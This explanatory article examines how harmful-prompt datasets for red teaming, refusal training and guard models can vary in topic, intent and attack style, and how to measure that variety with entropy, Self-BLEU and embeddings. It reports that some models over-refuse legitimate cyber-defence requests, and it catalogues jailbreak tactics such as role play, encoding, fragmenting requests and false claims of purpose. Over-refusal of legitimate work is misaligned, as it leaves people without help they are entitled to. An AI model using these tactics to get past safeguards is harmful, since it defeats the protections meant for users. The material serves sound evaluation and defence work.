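# Topic, intent and attack style as separate kinds of diversity in harmful-prompt datasets

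## Three ways in which harmful prompts can differ

A harmful-prompt dataset is a collection of requests that a language model should refuse or treat with caution, such as requests for help with fraud, instructions for building a weapon, or abuse aimed at a religious group. Some collections hold a hundred prompts and others tens of thousands. People wrote some of the prompts by hand, researchers took others from public websites and chat logs, and language models generated others.

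Developers use collections of harmful prompts to teach models to refuse. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, pairs each of about 5,000 harmful instructions with a safe refusal, so that training on the pairs reinforces refusal. Other collections train guard models, which are classifiers that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, often with a hazard category. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) uses one such collection, WildGuardMix, which has labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The remaining use is evaluation, in which a tester sends the prompts to a finished model and counts how often it gives harmful help.

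A narrow collection serves all of these uses badly. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), who generate attacks automatically in *Rainbow Teaming*, argue that a test with gaps leaves weaknesses undiscovered, and that safety training needs varied examples for the model to withstand varied attacks. Size is a poor guide to variety. The test set for the guard model *Reflex-Guard* (2026) began as 315 harmful queries in Bengali and was expanded to 800 by paraphrasing, which more than doubled its size without adding any new underlying requests.

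Collections can also be narrow in topic or in attack style, and prompts that widen the range of one need not widen the other. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sampled from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large log of real chatbot conversations, and reports that its harmful prompts cluster in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. To get ten prompts in each of 14 hazard categories, the researchers turned first to SORRY-Bench, a purpose-built benchmark. MaliciousInstruct, one of the test sets in *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026), is narrow in attack style. It consists of 100 direct instructions, with none of the role play and similar devices common in DAN, a set of prompts from public websites that try to get past a model's safeguards.

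### Topic, intent and attack style

The topic of a harmful prompt is its subject matter, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm. Dataset builders usually take topics from a hazard list. The intent is the specific result the user wants, however the request is worded. The attack style is the phrasing or tactic the user chooses to make the model comply, such as slang, role play, a fictional frame or an encoding.

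Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in plain words, for a phishing email that poses as a message from a bank and asks customers for their passwords. The topic is fraud, the intent is to obtain that email, and the request uses no particular attack style. Researchers often start with a plainly worded request like this, called a seed request, and make versions of it in different attack styles.

If the topic changes from fraud to hate, the user might ask just as plainly for a message that insults a colleague's religion. The intent changes too, because a topic is a group of intents and a request outside that group must have a different intent. But the intent can change without the topic. A user can stay within fraud and ask, in equally plain wording, for a fake invoice to send to a company's accounts department. Only the style changes if the user still wants the bank email but asks for it in heavy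 slang, or as a letter written by a character in a novel, provided that a successful answer still contains a usable phishing email. If the model only narrates a scene in which someone sends a clever message, without including the message itself, it has not fulfilled the seed request, and a tester who scores the answer as a success has let the intent change.

Prompts on the same topic can have different intents, so a list of topics cannot replace a list of intents. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, an OpenAI paper on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out that instructions for hijacking a car and guidance on laundering money both count as help with crime, but a model that refuses one may still comply with the other. They told a language model to write down the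 specific goal behind each prompt in an older dataset. They wanted criteria like "explains in detail how to embezzle money" and considered "explains how to commit a crime" too broad, a distinction that is a reasonable test for telling an intent from a topic.

The line between topic and intent depends on how finely prompts are sorted. *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline that generates refusal-training data, sorts prompts into the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, and then into 100 narrower ones. Fraud and money laundering become separate entries in the longer list. Many different requests still fit under each entry, so even the 100 are better read as narrow topics than as intents.

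Hazard lists also differ in where they place a given request. The phishing email has no entry of its own among TRIDENT's 100. It would fit there under fraud, which is classed as a non-violent crime, but it is also close to identity theft and account hacking, which come under privacy. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework from an unrelated group for generating jailbreak tests, lists phishing under "Fraud, Scams & Social Engineering" and financial crimes both there and under a general heading for criminal activity. In Rainbow Teaming, the email could go under "Fraud and Scams" or "Cybercrime and Hacking". Saying that one dataset covers more topics than another therefore means little until someone has sorted both by the same list.

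### Intent and purpose

A company's security team may ask for the same phishing email as a criminal, but use it to teach staff to spot phishing. Purpose is the intended use of the result, and it can be legitimate or harmful even when topic, intent and attack style are identical.

Much of the literature calls purpose "intent". Each matched set of test items in *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the task roughly fixed and varies the "intent" from benign through dual-use (open to both good and bad uses) to malicious. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), researchers at OpenAI had a model grade "user intent" as 0 (definitely benign), 1 (unclear) or 2 (definitely malicious). Such a grade doesn't show whether the user wanted an email, an invoice or a password.

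A model that mistakes wording for purpose can refuse legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. The purpose was the same in both groups, and the researchers conclude that the models treated the vocabulary as a sign of purpose.

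Purpose is also hard to separate from attack style because users can lie about it. If a user says that a phishing email is for staff training, the sentence states a purpose if it is true and is an attack style if it is false, but a dataset usually doesn't record which. In JailBound, Wu and colleagues show their generator turning a tax-fraud question into an apparent compliance inquiry, which would be an ordinary query if it came from a real compliance officer. Historical framing causes the same difficulty. Samvelyan and colleagues list "Historical Scenario" as an attack style, whereas the grading instructions in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* give a supposedly historical question that asks for a bomb recipe as an example of unclear intent. Both classifications are defensible, and a dataset builder has to choose one and record it.

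### Wording, tactics and vocabulary

Attack style covers both surface wording and tactics. Surface wording includes slang, misspellings and uncommon dialects, which make a request look unusual without hiding it. Tactics either give the model a reason to comply, such as a false claim of authority, or hide from it what the request is, for example by encoding the text.

The ten attack styles that Samvelyan and colleagues use mix wording with tactics. Slang, misspellings, technical terms and uncommon dialects are matters of wording. Role play, authority manipulation, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals and historical scenarios are tactics, and word play could be either. The nine attack types in JailBound are nearly all tactics, including nesting a request inside a scenario, splitting it into fragments, and forcing the answer to open with an agreeable phrase. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,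 2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, uses six "prompt framings": academic, system, structured, story, code and safety-paradox. None of the six corresponds to slang or dialect. So a dataset can cover every framing in MMJailBench and still contain no misspelt prompts, and a count of its "styles" would not show that they are missing.

Variety of vocabulary is how many different words a whole set of prompts contains and how rarely its phrases recur. It is distinct from wording, in the sense used above, and from tactics. In TRIDENT, Wu and colleagues treat it as a separate dimension from malicious intent and jailbreak tactics. They increase it by having a model write requests in the voices of invented characters, such as a scheming politician who asks formally and a cybercriminal who asks technically. Their measures include the type-token ratio, which divides the number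 of different words by the total number of words, and Self-BLEU, which scores how much the prompts in a set share short sequences of words.

Such measures are hard to interpret because nearly any change to a prompt affects them. A new topic adds new nouns, but writing "clients" for "customers" in the phishing request also adds a word, without changing the topic, intent or style. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for generating attacks on many subjects, gives the example of "make something explosive" and "assemble a detonator", which share a topic but no words. Adding an attack style can even make a set more repetitive, as when a tester pastes one fictional frame, word for word, in front of a hundred different requests.

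### One word, several meanings

The papers that separate these dimensions use a confusing range of names for them. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) has one of the clearer schemes. Its two dimensions are risk category (what harmful behaviour an attack draws out) and attack style (how it does so), and the researchers note that each category can be combined with many styles and vice versa. But the scheme leaves out intent, because it identifies harmful behaviour only by Llama Guard 3's hazard categories. Ten styles of the same phishing email would look the same in it as ten different frauds, each in its own style.

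The table sets the terms side by side. Numbers in it show how many categories or items a paper uses.

| Work | Topic | Intent | Attack style | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues, Rainbow Teaming | "risk category" (10) | "harmful behaviour", in one experiment (100) | "attack style" (10) | – |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | "risk category" (14) | – | "attack style" | – |
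| Beutel and colleagues, OpenAI | – | "goal" | "style or tactics" | – |
| Wu and colleagues, TRIDENT | "intent domain" (14), "malicious intent category" (100) | – | "jailbreak tactic" | – |
| Ding and colleagues, RedTopic | "topic" | "topic", "harmful goal" | "template" and other devices | – |
| Wang and colleagues, MMJailBench | "harm domain" (9) | "harmful intent" (272) | "prompt framing" (6) | – |
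| Wu and colleagues, JailBound | "risk category" (12), plus "application domain" (10) | "seed malicious intent" | "attack type" (9) | – |
| *OpenSafeIntent* | – | "underlying task" | – | "intent" |
| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* | – | – | – | "user intent" |

"Intent" is the least consistently used of these terms. It means a hazard category in TRIDENT, a specific harmful objective in MMJailBench and the user's purpose in OpenSafeIntent. TRIDENT's 14 "intent domains" are topics, since Llama Guard 3 defines them by the content of the model's answer (such as answers that encourage violent crime or contain erotica), regardless of what the user wanted. A reader of these papers could therefore take "intent diversity" to mean variety across 14 categories, 272 objectives or three levels of malice.

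The meaning of "topic" also varies between papers. Ding and colleagues distinguish the topic level, which they gloss as harmful goals, from the levels of sentences and single tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so their "topic" covers both the subject and the aim. In Rainbow Teaming, the word has no role in the safety experiments. Samvelyan and colleagues use it when they apply the method to quiz questions, where it means an ordinary subject area such as food and cooking.

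The OpenAI paper's "goal" is close to intent in the sense above, but some of the goals concern the style of the model's answer, which is separate from the style of the attack. Beutel and colleagues also study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in text from a web page or a tool, and their goals for that task include making the model answer like a pirate or in a hacker's spelling.

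JailBound's application domain is the one entry that does not quite fit the three dimensions. It is the setting of a request, such as healthcare or finance, as distinct from the harm. For example, a phishing email that poses as a hospital's and one that poses as a bank's share a risk category but differ in domain. Because the user wants a different email in each case, the difference is best treated as a small change of intent within one topic. Wu and colleagues track it separately, though, to see whether the same attack works better in some settings than in others.

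### Success rates, embeddings and crossed designs

Evaluations mostly report an attack success rate, the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer. These rates are not directly comparable across papers, even for the same prompts, because judges and thresholds differ. The judge is usually a model. When Samvelyan and colleagues had different judges rate the same 100 prompts and answers, GPT-4 judged 66% of the attacks successful, Llama Guard 77% and human annotators 70%. On a harm scale of 1 to 5, TRIDENT counts only a 5 as a success, while MMJailBench also counts a 4, so the same answer can be a failed attack in one paper and a successful one in the other. JailBound sets its threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and RedTopic uses a vote among five automatic judges.

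Researchers also often measure variety with a single number, a diversity score. Some scores, such as entropy, are calculated from the number of prompts in each category, and others from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts lie close together. A set of prompts scores as diverse if its embeddings lie far apart, so the score depends on which texts the model treats as similar. Ding and colleagues take their embeddings from a small version of Llama Guard 3, reasoning that a model trained to classify hazards will place prompts about the same hazard close together, largely regardless of phrasing.

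To find out which dimension is responsible for a result, researchers can use a crossed design, in which every seed request appears in every attack style. In MMJailBench, for example, Wang and colleagues combine 272 intents with six framings, five kinds of accompanying image and two ways of presenting the instruction (as text or as a picture of text), which makes 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 test items. If story framing succeeds more often than academic framing, easier requests cannot explain the difference, because both framings use the same 272 intents. Rainbow Teaming's main grid pairs ten risk categories with ten attack styles and keeps one prompt per pairing, but the request can change from one style to the next. In the fraud row, the slang prompt may ask for a phishing email while the role-play prompt asks for a forged cheque, so a difference in their success could come from the request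 rather than the style.

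## Why one diversity score can describe very different datasets

A common diversity score for prompts sorted into categories is entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the prompts are spread across the categories. A category with a share p of the prompts contributes p × log₂(1/p), and the entropy, H, is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a dataset has 64 prompts, 16 on each of four topics. Each topic contributes ¼ × 2 = ½, so the entropy is 2 bits. If 32 of the prompts concern fraud, 16 weapons, 8 hate and 8 self-harm, the entropy is 1.75 bits, and if all 64 concern fraud, it is zero.

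The effective number is two to the power of the entropy, which equals the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. It is 4 for the even dataset, about 3.4 for the uneven one and 1 for the dataset about fraud. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, shows why the effective number is easier to interpret than the entropy. In the book's example, an oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on 8 of 16 equal islands, which share no species and have an effective number of 4 species each. The overall effective number would fall from 64 to 32, but the entropy would fall only from 6 bits to 5, so the company could claim to preserve 83% of the diversity. A developer who deleted half of 64 equally common kinds of prompt could also claim to preserve 83% of the dataset's diversity.

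### The chain rule

Every harmful prompt has a topic, an intent and an attack style, and the entropy of a dataset can also be calculated over combinations of the three. The chain rule splits that total into parts:

H(topic, intent, style) = H(topic) + H(intent given topic) + H(style given topic and intent)

The entropy of intent given topic is the average entropy of the intents within each topic, with larger topics given more weight. The style term is the same kind of average, but of the entropy of styles within each group of prompts that share a topic and an intent.

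The parts add up because a bit corresponds to one yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities. To identify a randomly drawn prompt, you can ask about its topic, then its intent, then its style. The total in bits is roughly the average number of questions you need, and exactly that when the options at each step are equally common and their number is a power of two. Leinster gives a similar explanation using written French, in which the bits needed to send a symbol are the bits for the letter plus the bits for its accent.

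When entropies add, the corresponding effective numbers multiply. In one of Leinster's examples, half of a community belongs to a genus of 45 equally common species and the other half to a genus of 5. The effective number of species is 2 × √(45 × 5) = 30, although the community has 50 species. A dataset split equally between two topics, one with 45 equally common intents and the other with 5, would likewise have an effective number of 30 intents.

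### Three datasets with the same total

Three invented datasets each contain 64 distinct prompts. Dataset A has 16 topics with four intents in each, all in plain wording. Its entropy is 4 bits for topic, 2 for intent given topic and 0 for style. Dataset B has four topics with one intent in each, and each intent is written in the same 16 styles. Its entropy is 2 bits for topic, 0 for intent given topic and 4 for style. Dataset C has one topic with 16 intents, each written in the same four styles. Its entropy is 0 bits for topic, 4 for intent given topic and 2 for style.

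All three datasets have a total of 6 bits and an effective number of 64. Any 64 prompts have this total if no two share a combination of topic, intent and style, because each combination then makes up 1/64 of the dataset. The total therefore shows that no combination repeats, but not how much of the variety comes from topic, intent or style.

The three datasets would be useful for different tests. A developer who used A would learn how a model handles 64 plainly worded requests, but nothing about role play or encoded text. B would show which of 16 styles get past the model's safeguards, but only for four requests. C could suit a bank worried about fraud, but it would miss any weakness on other topics.

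Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, similarly object that the usual diversity scores for generated images and text mix variety that comes from the prompts with variety that the generator adds. They compare two sets of dog and bird pictures from the image generator DALL·E 3. One set shows many breeds and was made from similar prompts, and the other shows the same dog and bird in many scenes and was made from varied prompts. The usual scores rank the set with many scenes as more diverse, whereas the paper's new scores, which discount variety that follows from the prompts, rank the set with many breeds higher. Which ranking is more useful depends on which source of variety someone wants to measure.

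### When style and topic overlap

Splitting the total with the chain rule separates A, B and C, but it can still miss an important difference. Dataset D has the same 16 topics and 64 intents as A, but uses a different style for each topic. For example, all four fraud requests are in slang, and all four weapons requests use role play. Style never varies within a topic, so the chain rule gives 4 + 2 + 0 bits, the same as for A. The difference appears only in the overall style entropy, which is calculated from the style counts across all 64 prompts.

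| Dataset | Topic | Intent given topic | Style given topic and intent | Total | Style overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The overall entropy of style is not enough by itself either. It is 4 bits for both B and D, but each intent appears in all 16 styles in B and in only one style in D. A dataset's documentation therefore needs to give both the overall and the conditional entropy of style.

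Mutual information measures the overlap between style and topic. It is the overall style entropy minus the style entropy given topic. In B it is 4 − 4 = 0 bits, so knowing a prompt's style doesn't help predict its topic. In D it is 4 − 0 = 4 bits, so style predicts topic perfectly. Jalali and colleagues divide the variety of a generator's output in the same way, into a part that remains once the prompt is known and a part shared with the prompt.

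Separate counts don't show how much topic and style overlap. D has 16 topics and 16 styles, and a reader given only those counts might assume 256 pairings when D contains only 16. Adding the separate entropies is misleading for the same reason. Topic and style have 4 bits each in D, but their joint entropy is also 4 bits, not 8. Leinster proves that the joint entropy equals the sum only when the labels are independent. The share of D's variety attributed to each label also depends on the order of the calculation. Starting with style gives 4 bits for style, 0 for topic given style and 2 for intent, while starting with topic assigns the same 4 bits to topic and 0 to style.

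### What a classifier could wrongly learn

Suppose a developer uses D to train a guard model to name the hazard category of a prompt. The model can get every answer right by recognising the subject, or by associating slang with fraud and role play with weapons. Testing it on a request for a weapon written in slang would show which it had learned, but testing it on more prompts with the same pairings would not. If the developer then added plainly worded harmless prompts to teach the model to tell harmful from harmless, the model could again get every answer right from style alone. It might then flag a harmless question because it contained slang, and allow a harmful one because it was plainly worded.

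Classifiers learn shortcuts of this kind. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained small classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the internal activity of language models. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. One classifier, which used Llama-3.1-8B and a set of harmful requests called AdvBench, was 99.5% accurate on the original prompts but 20.6% accurate on the harmless copies, most of which it still labelled harmful. After GPT-4o paraphrased the copies, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The paraphrases may have changed more than the phrasing, and these classifiers are much simpler than a guard model. But *When Refusal Looks Safe* also found a shortcut in guard models from six families. In their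 training data, refusal wording appears almost exclusively with the label "unharmful".

A classifier can also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and measured how well a classifier could separate the two kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. Another classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Several of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source is enough to label their prompts correctly. However, a gap of 12.5 points remained among five datasets that contain both. Some of the drop could instead reflect kinds of attack missing from the training data.

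Fomin also tried several standard remedies during training, such as giving some examples more weight, but none closed the gap, which is a reason to remove overlaps from the data itself. Using only four styles, and giving each of the four intents in a topic a different one, would remove D's overlap without adding any prompts. Style would then have 2 bits both overall and within each topic, so it would no longer predict topic. However, each intent would still appear in only one style. Separating the effect of the style from that of the request would require a crossed design, with all 64 intents written in all four styles, for a total of 256 prompts.

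### Are topic and intent separate axes?

Style can vary while topic and intent stay fixed. But if every intent belongs to exactly one topic, the topic cannot change unless the intent changes too. Topic and intent are then two levels of a hierarchy, like genus and species, rather than independent axes.

In a hierarchy, a prompt's intent determines its topic, so the overall entropy of intent already includes the entropy of topic. A's 64 intents have 6 bits overall, 4 for topic and 2 for intent given topic. Adding topic's 4 bits to the 6 would count topic twice and give 10 bits, which is impossible for 64 prompts. A full grid of topics against intents is also impossible, because only 64 of its 16 × 64 = 1,024 cells could contain a prompt.

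"Intent" can also mean a kind of aim, such as getting instructions, propaganda or private data. The same kind of aim can occur in different topics, since a user can want instructions for fraud or for building a weapon, and propaganda for a terrorist group or against a religious minority. The four intents in each of A's topics could then be the same four aims, in which case intent would have 2 bits of entropy overall instead of 6. Topic and intent would be separate axes, and their overall entropies could be added.

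The chain rule is correct under both readings. If intents form a hierarchy with topics, the total can be shortened to H(intent) + H(style given intent), because the topic adds nothing once the intent is known. The sum of the three overall entropies, H(topic) + H(intent) + H(style), equals the total only if all three labels are independent in the dataset. This requires intents that cross topics, unless the dataset has a single topic, as C does. B has one intent in each of four topics, so its overall intent entropy is 2 bits in a hierarchy. If the intents are kinds of aim, it could be anything from 0 bits, if all four requests are for instructions, to 2 bits, if every aim is different.

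If "intent" means the specific result a prompt seeks, it fits the hierarchy as long as the hazard list puts each result under one topic. A dataset that labels some phishing emails as fraud and others as cybercrime breaks the hierarchy, so its total needs the full chain rule. If "intent" means the kind of aim, it is still worth recording as a separate label. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity has meaning only in a stated context, and that people must decide which differences matter before measuring it. For harmful prompts, that includes deciding which of the two meanings of "intent" to use.

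### How categories and labels affect the result

The same prompts can give different figures under different category lists. Merging A's 16 topics into four broader ones with 16 intents each would change the breakdown from 4 + 2 + 0 to 2 + 4 + 0 bits without changing any prompt. Longer lists also allow higher scores, up to about 3.8 bits for 14 categories and 6.6 for 100. The 6.21 bits that Wu and colleagues report for TRIDENT's main dataset, using 100 categories, therefore cannot be compared with a result from a 14-category list. Their dataset remained the most even of those they compared when they sorted the prompts by two other lists, which supports the ranking but not any particular number of bits.

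Dividing the entropy by its maximum gives a score between 0 and 1, but the score still depends on the length of the topic list. A dataset split equally among four topics scores 1 if the list has only those four and about 0.53 if it has 14. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) uses a score of this type for sets of generated ideas. Its categories are clusters of similar embeddings, and someone has to choose the number of clusters.

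Labelling errors can make a dataset look more varied than it is. If a labeller wrongly marked four of A's 64 plain prompts as hypotheticals, the overall style entropy would rise from 0 to 0.34 bits. If a labeller put every role-play prompt under violent crime, style and topic would appear to overlap. These errors matter because the labeller is often a model. In TRIDENT, GPT-4o-mini sorted the prompts into the 100 categories, and for *GLiGuard* (2026), a guard model, GPT-4.1 labelled unsafe training prompts with both a harm category and a jailbreak strategy.

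Entropy also ignores how similar two categories are. Leinster points out that it rates ten species of larch as just as diverse as ten very different kinds of tree. Likewise, if two phishing emails that pose as different banks are labeled as separate intents, entropy treats them as no more alike than a phishing email and instructions for a bomb. Scores based on the text itself, such as Self-BLEU and embedding distance, allow for degrees of similarity, but they can depend on the scoring model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) proposes a score based on how predictable each response is to a language model given the others, and acknowledges that a stronger or weaker model can score the same responses differently.

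Style entropy within an intent is only informative if the intent has several prompts. An intent with one prompt always scores 0, and one with four prompts can score at most 2 bits. Writing each of A's 64 intents in 16 styles would solve this, but it would take 1,024 prompts, and some would make little sense. A historical frame, for example, suits a question about an old weapon much better than a request for a living person's home address. Filtering can also leave gaps in a full grid of intents and styles. In TRIDENT, Wu and colleagues disguised each request in six ways but used only the versions that got past Llama-3.1-8B's safeguards. If a disguise works better on some topics than on others, this filter will link style to topic even though every request was disguised in all six ways.

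Real users don't spread their requests evenly over a grid either. An average success rate across all 1,024 prompts would weight rare and common combinations equally, so it would not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. Estimating this requires prompts in realistic proportions, which may well include some overlap between style and topic.

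## Tests of what diversity scores measure

Entropy requires a label for every prompt, so scores calculated directly from the text are more convenient for large sets of generated prompts. But their formulas don't refer to topic, intent or style, so researchers have to test which of the three a score responds to.

### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a score from machine translation. It measures how many of the words and short phrases in a text also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU uses the other prompts in the same set as the references. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) applies it to sets of questions with this formula:

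Self-BLEU = average, over all prompts, of BLEU(prompt, all other prompts)

Self-BLEU is 1 for identical texts and 0 for completely different ones (*Intent Factored Generation*, 2025), so researchers often report 1 minus Self-BLEU as the diversity score.

Suppose a set contains only these two prompts:

- Write an email that urges bank customers to share their passwords.
- Write an email that urges football fans to attack their rivals.

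Each prompt has 11 words, 7 of which also occur in the other prompt, a share of 0.64. Each has 10 pairs of neighbouring words, 4 of which also occur in the other prompt, a share of 0.40. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares, which is √(0.64 × 0.40) ≈ 0.50. It also penalises texts shorter than their reference, but these two are equally long. The diversity score is therefore about 0.50.

If the second prompt is instead "Draft a message pressing account holders for login details," it shares no words with the first, so Self-BLEU is 0 and the diversity score is 1, the highest possible. Both prompts now ask for much the same phishing email, yet this pair scores twice as high as the pair that combined fraud with violence. A high score is evidence of varied wording but not, by itself, of varied topics or intents.

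The score also depends on its settings. The diversity of the first pair rises to 0.62 if BLEU counts phrases of up to four words, as it commonly does, and falls to 0.36 if it counts only single words. Self-BLEU figures from papers with different settings are therefore not comparable. Self-BLEU also tends to rise as a set grows, even when the new prompts are as varied as the old ones, because the formula above counts a phrase as shared if any other prompt contains it. Ding and colleagues avoid this in RedTopic by comparing prompts two at a time.

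### Embedding distance

Embeddings can place two paraphrases close together even if they share no words. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The distance is 1 − cos(a, b). *Multi-Novelty* (2025), which tries to make generated text more varied, averages this distance over all pairs of texts.

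A hypothetical embedding has only two numbers, the first determined by a prompt's subject and the second by its phrasing. A plain request for the bank email is (1, 1), the same request framed as a story is (1, −1), and a plain request about weapons is (−1, 1). The plain bank request has a cosine similarity of 0 with each of the others, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 and 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0. A set containing the bank request in both styles therefore has a mean cosine distance of 1, the same as a set containing the two plain requests on different topics.

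Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, none of them labeled "subject" or "phrasing". Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, describe embeddings as capturing both meaning and style, and note that researchers have no standard for choosing among the many models available. They measured the diversity of human writing with seven embedding models and four word-based scores, all chosen in advance. In their study, 200 people wrote short stories, with or without an AI assistant. The word-based scores alone would have suggested that the assistant had no lasting effect, because they showed almost no difference between the two groups' finished stories. Most of the embedding scores still rated the AI-assisted stories as more alike.

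Averaging the distance over all pairs of prompts can also hide repetition. A set with 50 copies each of two prompts that are a distance of 1 apart has a mean distance of about 0.51, because slightly more than half of its pairs combine the two. A set of 100 different prompts, each 0.4 from all the others, scores only 0.4. One remedy is to compare each prompt only with its nearest neighbours, which gives the set of copies a score of 0.

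Another possible test of a score is whether it agrees with human judgement. *PLDiv* (2026) compared four diversity metrics with human ratings of story endings, dialogue replies and three-word completions, using five embedding models. The metrics' agreement with the ratings varied most on story endings. The paper's own metric is insensitive to repeated texts and agreed better with the ratings after the researchers removed exact duplicates. These results come from ordinary text, and a single human rating of overall diversity is as ambiguous as a single score.

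### A test with known topics and templates

A more informative test is to build sets that vary in one respect and see which scores rise. Ding and colleagues did this to validate RedTopic's topic score. To compute the score, they embed each prompt together with the model's answer, find the pair's k nearest neighbours, and subtract its average cosine similarity to them from 1. Including the answer may help when a disguised prompt only hints at its subject, but the same prompts can then score differently when sent to different models.

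To choose an embedding model, the researchers first checked whether a mixture of harmful topics scored higher than any single topic. It did with the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, but not with CLIP, a model that matches text to images. They then compared seven sets of prompts. Three sets each used one template (a fixed attack text that can carry different requests) for many topics. Another three each covered one topic (economic harm, health advice or malware) in many templates. The seventh varied both topic and template.

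| Score × 100 | One template, many topics | One topic, many templates (economic harm, health, malware) | Many of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 embeddings | 15.24, 15.18, 10.85 | 5.27, 2.64, 3.12 | 15.68 |
| DuoGuard embeddings | 14.70, 12.09, 11.24 | 16.56, 13.90, 9.85 | 20.96 |
| Qwen3Guard embeddings | 26.31, 12.47, 20.79 | 19.27, 17.41, 13.70 | 28.54 |
| Sentence embeddings | 20.88, 27.15, 23.54 | 49.69, 25.71, 48.61 | 55.63 |
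| Word overlap (from Self-BLEU) | 3.71, 1.12, 1.78 | 7.41, 2.67, 8.63 | 18.14 |

With Llama Guard, the many-topic sets scored at least 10.85 and the single-topic sets at most 5.27. Varying the templates as well as the topics raised the highest score only slightly, from 15.24 to 15.68. General-purpose sentence embeddings mostly gave higher scores to the single-topic sets, which ranged from 25.71 to 49.69, than to the many-topic sets, which ranged from 20.88 to 27.15. The ranges overlap because of the health set, which also has little variety of wording by the Self-BLEU score. For economic harm and malware, the sentence-embedding score was nearly twice as high for a set about one topic as for a set about many.

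Ding and colleagues conclude that guard models filter out differences of wording and preserve differences of topic, but their figures support this for only one of the three guard models. Qwen3Guard's score for one of the many-topic sets was 12.47, lower than all three of its single-topic scores. DuoGuard's average was slightly higher for the single-topic sets (13.4) than for the many-topic sets (12.7). Guard models evidently don't all have this property, so a different one would need the same test before being used to measure topic diversity.

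Even the result for Llama Guard is preliminary. The paper gives one figure per set and doesn't indicate how much it would change if the researchers drew the prompts again. They also chose Llama Guard partly because it did best on these sets, and a model picked this way often does somewhat worse on new data.

The experiment didn't vary intent within a topic. Llama Guard was trained to recognise hazard categories, so its embeddings may place the phishing email close to the fake invoice and treat a hundred different frauds much like a hundred versions of one. The single-topic scores of 2.64 to 5.27 could reflect differences in intent, traces of the templates or both. A direct test would compare two sets of plainly worded fraud requests, one with many intents and the other with many paraphrases of a single intent. Without such a test, a high Llama Guard score is reasonable evidence of variety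 in broad topics, but a set with a low score could still contain many intents.

### Two generators with similar wording scores

Ding and colleagues then used the scores to compare programs that generate attacks. One was CALM, an earlier program whose training encourages varied wording but has no separate reward for varied topics. Against GPT-4o, CALM scored 20.94 for token diversity (the word-overlap score in the table above) and 1.07 for topic diversity. RedTopic scored 21.91 and 13.89. Their token scores are almost equal, but RedTopic's topic score is about 13 times as high. The paper's example prompts are consistent with this, since CALM's are set in a courtroom, a dentist's office and a campaigner's home but repeatedly involve assassins.

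Topic diversity can also be high without varied wording. ASTRAL, which combines listed attack strategies with listed harm categories, scored 13.74 for topic diversity and 0.00 for token diversity against GPT-4o. However, these scores include only successful attacks, and only 6.6% of ASTRAL's attacks succeeded.

This restriction also complicates the comparison between CALM and RedTopic. The table gives their results for GPT-4o and for r1-Qwen-14b, an open-weight model. Diversity scores are again multiplied by 100.

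| Generator | Target model | Attack success rate | Token diversity | Sentence diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | GPT-4o | 82.70% | 20.94 | 45.99 | 1.07 |
| RedTopic | GPT-4o | 23.60% | 21.91 | 51.62 | 13.89 |
| CALM | r1-Qwen-14b | 30.25% | 25.85 | 60.41 | 7.98 |
| RedTopic | r1-Qwen-14b | 62.05% | 23.13 | 63.14 | 6.57 |

RedTopic had the higher topic score on all of the seven target models except r1-Qwen-14b. In both cases shown, the generator with more successful attacks had the lower topic score. The formula may partly explain this, because it compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours, which tend to be closer in a larger set. Against GPT-4o, CALM had 3.5 times as many successful prompts as RedTopic. This difference is unlikely to explain all of the 13-fold gap in topic scores, but it could explain some of it. Comparing random samples of equal size would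 show how much.

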